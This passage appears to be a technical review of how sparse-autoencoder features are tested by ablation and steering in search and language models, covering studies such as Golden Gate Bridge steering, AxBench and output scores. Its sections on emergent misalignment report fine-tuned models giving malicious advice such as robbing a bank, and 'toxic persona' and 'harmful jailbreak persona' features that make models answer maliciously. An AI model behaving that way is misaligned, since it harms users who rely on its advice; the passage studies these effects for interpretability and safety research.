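This is good evidence that the selected features help with search on new queries. The control matches the key features in number, but not necessarily in how often or how strongly they are active. The key features are probably active more often, because Cai and colleagues chose them by counting how often they were active on both texts, so setting them to zero may remove more of each vector. Each edit also changed 256 or 1,024 features at once, so the results are little evidence about whether a user can steer a search with a single labelled feature. Cai and colleagues also did not compare the edits with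 rewriting the query.

### Lee's argument from successful edits

Lee argues that successful edits suggest that the features are more than correlations or rough clusters, and that their directions represent specific units of meaning. When Lee pushed a vector along the "Written in French language" direction, Contra produced recognisable but broken French. The feature's activations alone could not have shown that the decoder would respond this way.

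But a rough cluster could pass the same test. Suppose a researcher takes the average embedding of nautical sentences, subtracts the average of all sentences, and adds the difference to a new embedding. This should move the new embedding towards those of nautical sentences, and a decoder trained to turn embeddings into text will probably produce text about ships. The direction works because it is correlated with nautical text, and the researcher doesn't need an SAE to find it.

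The better argument for Lee's view is that some edits changed little besides what was intended. A difference between averages might add the old-fashioned style of many texts about ships along with the ships, while a good feature would add only the ships. To test this, a researcher could apply both directions to many passages, adjust the strengths until the results are equally nautical, and compare how much of the rest of the text stays the same. Lee's examples make it plausible that the features would preserve more, but there are too few examples to show it.

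The case for Lee's conclusion is weaker in search, because moving an embedding in any direction will change the ranking, whereas a decoder has to turn the edited embedding into coherent text.

### How the embedding model computes its vector

These edits don't show how the embedding model produced the vector, because they are made after the model has run. A nautical feature might come from a few particular words or from the meaning of the whole passage, and adding its direction to the vector would have the same effect in either case.

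To study the computation, researchers have to intervene inside the model. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, did this with TAS-B, a small embedding model for search. They wanted to know how it registers that a document contains a word from the query. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two versions of a document, one with "snowfall" added at the end and one with a filler word instead. They ran the model on both, then transplanted one internal activation from the "snowfall" run into a new run on the filler version, which is called activation patching. The effect of a patch is

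$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{snowfall}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

where *s* is the document's score for the query. If the filler version scores 80, the "snowfall" version 90 and the patched run 86, the patch recovers 0.6 of the difference.

TAS-B has 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Chen and colleagues traced much of the effect to four of them. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiment with a refined set-up and narrowed this down to three, one in each of the first three layers. When they added the word at the end of a document, the first two heads mainly attended to other occurrences of the same word. The third attended more to the special token from which TAS-B computes the final embedding.

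These heads mattered mainly for documents that already ranked high. When van Marken and Petcu put the extra word at the beginning of the document, patching the same heads *lowered* the score, so their effect depends on the word's position. The experiments used only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, for which the extra word changed the scores most, so the heads may matter less for other queries.

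A researcher could combine this method with an SAE by patching one head at a time and measuring how much a feature's activation changes in the final embedding. This would help identify the parts of the model that produce the feature.

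## Intervening on a feature inside a language model

Later layers process any edit made inside a language model, so a researcher can't calculate its effect from the vectors alone, although they can in a search engine. They have to run the model with and without the edit and compare the results. This comparison needs precautions because the output can change for reasons unrelated to the feature's label.

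### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a "France" feature helps a model complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of". They first choose a layer and the token positions to edit. In a late layer, ablating the feature only at "Paris" may do nothing, because earlier layers have already copied the information to the end of the sentence. Trying several layers and positions shows whether a null result is specific to one choice. In a steering experiment, the researcher can edit only the tokens of the model's answer, so the edit can't have made the model misread the question.

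Next they choose whether to ablate the feature, which tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, or steer with it, which tests whether it is sufficient. Steering can mean fixing the activation at a high value or adding the decoder direction, and these differ when the activation varies between tokens. If the activation is 2 on one token and 0 on another, fixing it at 5 adds 3 times the decoder direction to the first token's vector and 5 times to the second's, whereas adding the direction changes both vectors by the same amount.

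To avoid counting the SAE's reconstruction error as an effect of the feature, the researcher can subtract only the feature's contribution from the original vector, which leaves the error in place, or compare the ablated reconstruction with the full one, as Hoang and colleagues do. Suppose the logit of "France" is 12.0 in the unedited model, 10.5 when the full reconstruction replaces the original vector, and 10.2 when the researcher also ablates the feature. The feature accounts for only 0.3 of the total drop of 1.8, and the reconstruction error accounts for the other 1.5. The two methods can give somewhat different answers, because later layers may respond differently to the original vector and its reconstruction.

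The researcher should also test the intervention at several strengths, because a weak one may miss a real effect and a strong one may make the output incoherent. An effect that appears only far above the feature's usual activations is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

Matched controls test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. If ablating the France feature lowers the logit of "France" by 0.3, and ablating other features of similar frequency and strength lowers it by 0.28 on average, little of the drop is specific to the France feature.

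Someone who tries 1,000 features on 20 prompts will find a few that seem to work just by luck, and should test those on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

Finally, the researcher should measure the intended effect, side effects and fluency separately. For the France feature, this means checking whether the model mentions France more often, whether it still answers questions about Japan correctly, and whether its sentences still make sense. A single combined score can stay high while one of the three gets much worse.

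### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known early example comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, 65% of which were dead. One of its features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

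They wanted to show that the concept is reliably present when this feature is active (specificity), and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

To measure specificity, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The reading notes *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* object that the text usually isn't about the bridge at all when the feature is active. Both can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones, in which case the label describes only the feature's strongest activations well.

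In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the most striking evidence that features steer behaviour came from raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest value in the training data, which made the model identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a broader effect, in which the model's responses begin to focus on the bridge as the feature's value increases.

This is good evidence that the direction is enough to make the model mention the bridge, but not that the model relies on the feature at its usual, much weaker activations.

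### High scores for false answers

Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude scored each response from 0 to 100 for whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

| Strength | Style | Facts about the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | a few elements of pirate speech | not described |
| 0.6 | full pirate speech | mostly correct, but the size is wrong |
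| 1.0 | full pirate speech | many wrong, with some quantities in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | still scored highly | all wrong |

The score rose sharply at a strength of about 0.5, when the style shifted completely. It was still high at 1.4, where every factual claim was false. The false claims didn't lower the score because Goodfire's instructions to the judge covered coherence and style but not accuracy. Goodfire suggests having the judge check the facts as well, perhaps as a separate score, and warns that similar problems may remain.

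Goodfire doesn't know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. Any large push might do it, or the model might be playing a pirate who would get astronomy wrong, which would fit its mention of knots. Pushing equally hard along unrelated features would help separate these explanations. If the model still recalled the facts under those pushes, the pirate character would be the more likely cause.

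Steering can also make text less coherent. This was a significant problem for current methods in *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outside evaluation of Auto Steer, Goodfire's method for choosing features and strengths automatically.

### Side effects that the label does not predict

Anthropic followed its bridge demonstration with a more systematic test. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. They ran every evaluation on every feature, so they could see effects they were not looking for.

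When the steering factor was varied from −20 to 20, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the loss of accuracy depends more on the size of the steering factor than on the concept.

Even within this range, some features had effects that were hard to predict from the texts that activate them. When the researchers raised a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, though the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. The increase in gender bias is also surprising for a feature with "awareness" in its label. Anthropic points out that an automatic label gives the topic of the activating texts, but not whether raising the feature will produce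 more or less of something.

The political features behaved similarly. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas raising the feature about immigration increased it by only 3.9. The two views often go together in politics, which the features may reflect. Measuring only the abortion answers would have made the edit look precise.

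Some of the unexpected results were good. Steering with features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of one benchmark, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy on that benchmark.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic estimated them from only ten sampled answers per question, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect how the model writes freely. The edit also applied to the whole prompt, so some of the side effects may come from a change in how the model processed the question. Even with these limitations, predicting a feature's effect from its label is still risky.

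### From comparing models to changing behaviour

Anthropic started with labelled features and looked for their effects, whereas a team at OpenAI started with a behaviour, emergent misalignment, and looked for the features behind it. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In one case, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

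In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran 44 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning. This ranking is correlational, and they used it only to pick 1,000 candidates.

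They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This limit prevents a feature from scoring well by making the model incoherent. It also makes the comparison fairer, since features differ in how strongly they can be steered before the answers degrade. Ten features remained at the end.

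The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to take on a character without rules. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

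Measuring different kinds of misbehaviour separately also revealed a difference that a single misalignment score would have hidden. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

In another experiment, turning up the toxic persona feature made the original model better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. This suggests that fine-tuning on incorrect advice would amplify the feature because activating it improves the model's predictions.

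Together these results are strong evidence that the direction can produce misaligned behaviour, but weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models' misalignment depends on it. Steering away from a feature subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the feature is inactive, so it can push the activation along that direction past zero, towards the opposite of the persona. Ablation would be a more direct test. Wang and colleagues also chose the ten features using the same 44 prompts as for their main results, which probably makes the effects look a little larger than they would on new prompts.

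Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models and added two controls. For the first, they compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on *good* advice about the same subject, so that features for the subject itself, such as medical language, would cancel out. They took the 200 features that had increased most for each subject and used the labels to select 25 to 39 candidates per model. They then measured how often the steered model gave misaligned answers, again allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent.

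Only 25 of the 126 candidates worked. The most effective was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, which made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. How much a feature's activation increased did not predict how well it steered the model, so the ranking alone could not distinguish the 25 effective candidates from the rest.

The second control was to steer 50 random features per model, drawn from the same lists of features that had increased.

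| Model | Average misalignment, selected features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This rules out the idea that pushing the model along just any of these features would make it malicious. Most of the selected features had no effect, which is why their averages are low.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to repair the misaligned models by steering away from features that had caused misalignment. In Gemma 2, steering away from a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. But steering away from the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. Steering towards a feature can evidently cause a behaviour even when a fine-tuned model produces that behaviour in some other way.

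The evaluation used only 30 answers to each of eight questions, all graded by GPT-4o-mini. Small differences between features are therefore not very informative, but the gap between 62% and almost zero is far too large to be noise.

### Ablating features for single words

Misalignment is hard to define, so it is hard to say exactly what a persona feature should do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied much simpler features, which respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". If such a feature matters to the model's output, ablating it should lower the logit of that word.

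To find these features, they compared each decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses to represent its input tokens. They kept a feature if its direction matched one token much better than any other. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the cosine similarities with the two best-matching tokens, the gap is

$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

A direction with similarities of 0.60 and 0.15 has a gap of 0.75. Cho and colleagues kept features whose gap was in the top 1% for their layer and whose best similarity was above 0.2.

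They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model and subtracted the feature's contribution wherever it was active, leaving the reconstruction error in place. As controls, they ablated features that were not tied to a single word but had similar average activations, and measured the same word's logit at the same positions. They did this for every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE family, which gave 208 layer conditions.

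The SAEs came from three families, each with its own training method. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens. LlamaScope uses TopK.

In 178 of the 208 conditions, ablating the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did, after a correction for the number of tests. Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. They used it to check whether an ablation disturbed any later layer, and whether the word roughly kept its rank at the edited layer (its rank number at most doubled).

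| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers whose ablation disturbed a later layer | Features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
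| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

A significant drop can still be tiny. For Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the median drop in the word's logit was 0.0024, which would reduce the odds of the word by about a quarter of one percent if the other logits stayed the same. The average drop in the last quarter of that model's layers was 0.26, which would reduce the odds by 23%. Ablations in early layers had little direct effect on the output but disturbed the layers after them more.

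Part of the drop may come from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. They selected directions that resemble the word's own vector, and removing such a direction might lower the word's logit whatever the feature's role. To test this, they compared the features with others whose directions were as similar to the word's vector as possible. Removing the single-word features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests. But close matches were rare, and in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, against 1.9 for the single-word features. The single-word features seem to have an effect that similarity to the word's vector doesn't explain, but that effect is smaller than the full drop.

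The choice of SAE also changed the results within a single model. In Gemma 3 1B, the drop was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues also compared 627 cases in which both families had a feature for the same word in the same layer of the same model. Ablating the BatchTopK feature pushed the word down 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. The difference was much larger for some tokens. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered its logit by 2.72 with BatchTopK and 0.38 with GemmaScope. The two families agreed most on tokens from code and mathematics and least on common function words.

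The rule that decides which features are active doesn't fully explain these differences. GemmaScope, which uses JumpReLU, had smaller effects than BatchTopK, but in a comparison of SAEs with the same dictionary size on one layer, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features. The number of active features also mattered. Ablating a single-word feature lowered the logit by 0.152 on average when a TopK SAE used 25 features per token, but by only 0.036 when it used 100. This is probably because the SAE spreads the same information over more features, so each one contributes less.

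Cho and colleagues go further and state that LlamaScope features are redundant on the same base model where the other families' features are not. Their experiments don't support this, because they tested LlamaScope only on Llama and DeepSeek, and the other two families only on Gemma models in the full-depth tests. Either the language models or the SAEs could explain the contrast in the last two columns of the table.

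### Redundancy

The LlamaScope results also show that a feature can contribute to a word's score without being essential. The median drop in score on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.37, the largest of the seven combinations, yet 98% of the words kept roughly the same rank. A word that leads the next candidate by 3 logits would still be in first place after losing 0.37.

Redundancy can also hide a feature's contribution completely. Suppose two features, "France" and "Paris", both have an activation of 2, and the later layers respond only to the higher activation. Ablating either feature leaves the maximum at 2, so the answer stays the same, but ablating both lowers it to 0, and the model no longer answers "France". Someone who ablated the features one at a time would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

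The backup can also be in the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Leaving this error in place keeps the researcher from attributing the effects of the SAE's mistakes to the feature, but it also preserves any information about France that the error contains.

An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the model could do without that feature, at those positions and on those prompts. To look for backup features, the researcher can ablate several related features together, or ablate at every token, and compare the result with ablating an equally large group of unrelated features. This control is especially important because removing enough features will damage any answer.

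Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tried a group ablation as part of a five-stage method: state the hypotheses, extract features, test them causally, check them under new conditions, and measure how well they would work as monitors. Munigety tested the method on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) as it completed sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", and found features that were active when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of these features lowered that name's lead over the other name by an average of about 0.7 logits, from a baseline of about 3.8, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

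Ablating 15 of these features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Most of the features respond to different names, so ablating all 15 removes roughly one feature that matters for a prompt about Mary. This result is expected from the single ablations, so it is not good evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant ways to do the task. A better test would use prompts about Mary and ablate every feature that responds to her name.

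Munigety also reports that more selective features tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is based on only ten features, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

The most useful part of the method is testing separately, on new wording, whether a feature fires and whether ablating it changes the output. When Munigety changed the sentence to the form "it was Tom who handed a book to", the features still fired almost as strongly on their names, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The model's lead for the right name fell much less, from 3.73 to 3.22. The experiment used a very small SAE and had no random features for comparison, so the exact numbers may not hold in other settings. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the ablation on new prompts as well as checking that the feature still fires.

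## Choosing which feature to steer and comparing it with simpler methods

To make a language model write about wine, people usually search the feature labels for "wine", or look through the food region of a feature map, and steer with the feature they find. Most labels come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so this search finds features that detect text about wine, but steering with them may not make the model write about it.

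*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the names of months, but only when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. This makes sense because a year often comes next in such dates, but someone who found the feature by searching for "months" would not expect it. A map based on labels would have the same problem, since it would place this feature among the other month features.

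### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares SAE feature steering with several simpler methods. The model receives an instruction, such as "Write a poem", and must follow it while incorporating a given concept, such as baseball. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features, which should favour the SAE because every concept has a feature with a matching label.

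A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept (*c*), follows the instruction (*i*) and is fluent (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent response that follows the instruction but brings in the concept awkwardly scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a response scores 0 if it leaves out the steered concept or only repeats the word "baseball".

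Prompting adds an instruction before the task, written by a language model, to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights, here on texts that contain the concept. ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, uses examples to learn a direction for both detecting the concept and steering towards it.

Difference-in-means is the simplest way to get a steering direction from examples. The researcher runs a set *P* of texts with the concept and a set *N* without it through the model, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

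$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

If the averages are (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2), *v* is their difference, (0.6, 0.2). Steering adds a multiple of *v* to the model's activations. This is the same subtraction as in the earlier example with nautical sentences. The method requires labelled texts but no SAE.

These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, out of a maximum of 2:

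| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The last row tests whether bad labels explain the low steering scores. Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, instead of relying on the label. The features chosen this way were much better detectors. Averaged over all the models and layers in the benchmark, the chance that a text with the concept activated the feature more than a text without it rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature can evidently detect a concept well and still be a poor way to make the model write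 about it.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. To tell the two apart, they apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction and take the 20 tokens whose logits it raises most. For a wine feature, these might include "wine", "wines" and "vineyard".

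The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score requires an intervention:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and note the rank and probability of each of the 20 tokens as the next token.
2. Run it again, raising the feature by ten times the highest activation that any feature had on the prompt.
3. In each run, take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank *r* and probability *p*, and compute the value below, where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
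4. Subtract the value without the intervention from the value with it.

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}$$

For example, suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens. Without the intervention, the best-ranked wine token is in 5,000th place with a probability of 0.00001, so *P* is 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 0.00001. With the intervention, "wine" is in first place with a probability of 0.40, so the output score is about 0.40. Suppose another feature favours the same 20 tokens, but raising it only moves the best one up to 2,500th place, with a probability of 0.00004. Its output score is about 0.00003, and steering with it will probably not produce text about wine.

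The rank makes little difference in this example because any token with a noticeable probability is already near the top of a very long list. The score is therefore roughly the probability of the best token. *P* is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so researchers can also skip the run without the intervention.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it moderately had no clear effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted the token "hair" and had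 an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

A few features scored high on both, but these tended to produce words that go with the concept. For instance, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

The team then removed features with low output scores and counted how often the steered model used any of the 20 tokens. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 per text with no filter to 1.1–1.4 with a threshold of 0.9, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the filter and success. AxBench is a better test, since its judge looks for the concept in the label:

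| SAE features on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's reported scores. Their own rerun without a filter scored much higher than AxBench had reported, and the filter improved on that rerun by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions, or because the judge's ratings are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

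The way Arad and colleagues combined the ratings may matter too. They averaged each rating over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. Suppose one fluent response includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another fluent response follows the instruction but omits the concept. Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, so the score is 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so it isn't safe to compare the filtered SAE scores directly with the published scores for LoRA or difference-in-means.

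The filtered average also covers only the features that pass the filter, whereas prompting and LoRA were tested on every concept on the list. A user who wants a concept whose feature fails the filter needs another feature or another method. Still, the results with and without the filter were judged and scored the same way, so comparing them gives good evidence that the output score identifies features that steer better.

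### Matching features to labelled texts

Jørgensen and Hansen got SAE steering close to LoRA's published score with a different method. They labelled features using the tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, physics and sports. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired. If this share was above a threshold, they treated the feature as predicting a tag. They then scored how well each feature predicted each tag.

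The usual measure for this is the F1 score, which depends on how common the tag is. To compare tags fairly, they reweighted the false alarms as if every tag occurred on one post in 1,000:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{0.999\,\pi}{0.001\,(1-\pi)}$$

*TP* is the number of posts with the tag that the feature finds, *FN* the number it misses, *FP* the number of false alarms, and π the share of posts that have the tag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature finds 60 of them and gives 5 false alarms. The ordinary F1 score is 120/(120 + 5 + 40) = 0.73. With π = 0.01, *w* is about 10, so each false alarm counts ten times and the score falls to 0.57. This weighting favours high thresholds, where the feature fires throughout a post. Jørgensen and Hansen think this suits the data because people often leave out tags for topics they mention only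 briefly.

They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, choosing the steering strength separately for each pair. For several forums, the features scored about as well as the published LoRA result; they scored below prompting overall but came close to it on the rating for including the concept.

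Leaving out the output score made little difference. This is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results, because the rest of the selection uses only correlations between features and tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their original automatic labels. The improvement therefore came partly from choosing better features, not only from writing better labels.

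Labelled data helped here but not in AxBench, and one likely reason is how each study chose its concepts. AxBench fixed the list of concepts and then looked for the best feature for each. Jørgensen and Hansen started with many tags and kept only those that some feature matched well, so they could leave out any concept that the SAE represented badly. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has such a feature for whatever concept a user needs.

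The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because they didn't run LoRA with their new tags. Prompting scored higher with those tags than with the AxBench labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. One of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't need labelled data, but this method needs texts in which people have already marked the concept. A researcher could also use the same texts to compute a difference-in-means.

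### Interpretability scores and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with features that are easier to label also steer better. If so, a researcher could choose an SAE by its label scores. They compared 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five training methods and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could use the labels to predict when the features fire, and how well 100 of the features steered on an AxBench-style test.

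Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of SAE pairs in which the one with the higher label score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Here τ was 0.298, so about 65% of the 4,005 pairs agreed and 35% did not. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54), and there was no clear relationship among those with 320 or more.

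Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model. Their measure is the change in token confidence, which in its default form is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{with}} + \log p_{\text{without}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the most likely next token, with and without raising the feature. If this probability rises from 0.30 to 0.75, Δ*C* is −0.92 with natural logarithms. They kept features with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't check whether the favoured tokens have anything to do with the feature.

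| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

This independently confirms that the output score helps. The new measure did better still, by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. The paper's abstract instead reports 52.52%, which is the average gap in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection. The researchers sorted the features into tiers by Δ*C*, tested groups of them for steering and kept the best group for each SAE. This favours groups that scored well by luck, which may explain part of the new measure's advantage.

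After this selection, Kendall's τ fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.26). Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that for the best steering features, interpretability is at best irrelevant. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, that a high average label score does not help in choosing an SAE once the researcher selects features by effect. The label score still described the SAE as a whole, so the selected features could be easier or harder to label than the rest.

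Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored individual features for interpretability and steerability, though in an SAE for images. Of its 65,536 features, 39% were above average for interpretability, 44% for steerability, and 19% for both. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% would be above average for both (0.39 × 0.44). In this SAE, knowing that a feature is easy to interpret therefore barely helps predict whether it can steer.

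### Labels written from the output

Another remedy is to keep searching by label but change how the labels are generated. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues add two methods to the usual one, which labels a feature from the texts that activate it. The first gives the labelling model the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, as in the logit lens. The second increases the feature's activation and gives the labelling model the tokens whose scores change most.

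For the month feature, a label based on activating texts would mention dates and months, while the second output-based method should pick up the digits of years, so someone looking for a feature that produces years could find it. The output-based labels were often more abstract than those based on activating texts. Combining all three methods gave the best labels both for predicting when a feature fires and for describing what raising it does.

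*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label from a feature's top contexts can name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". To test whether a label describes what a feature causes, the paper steers every feature on the same six prompts. Three ask the model about its own interests and three are practical, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. A feature that seems to be about introspection may have a quite different effect on the soup recipe, which a researcher would miss by steering only on introspective prompts.

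### Correlating features with correct answers

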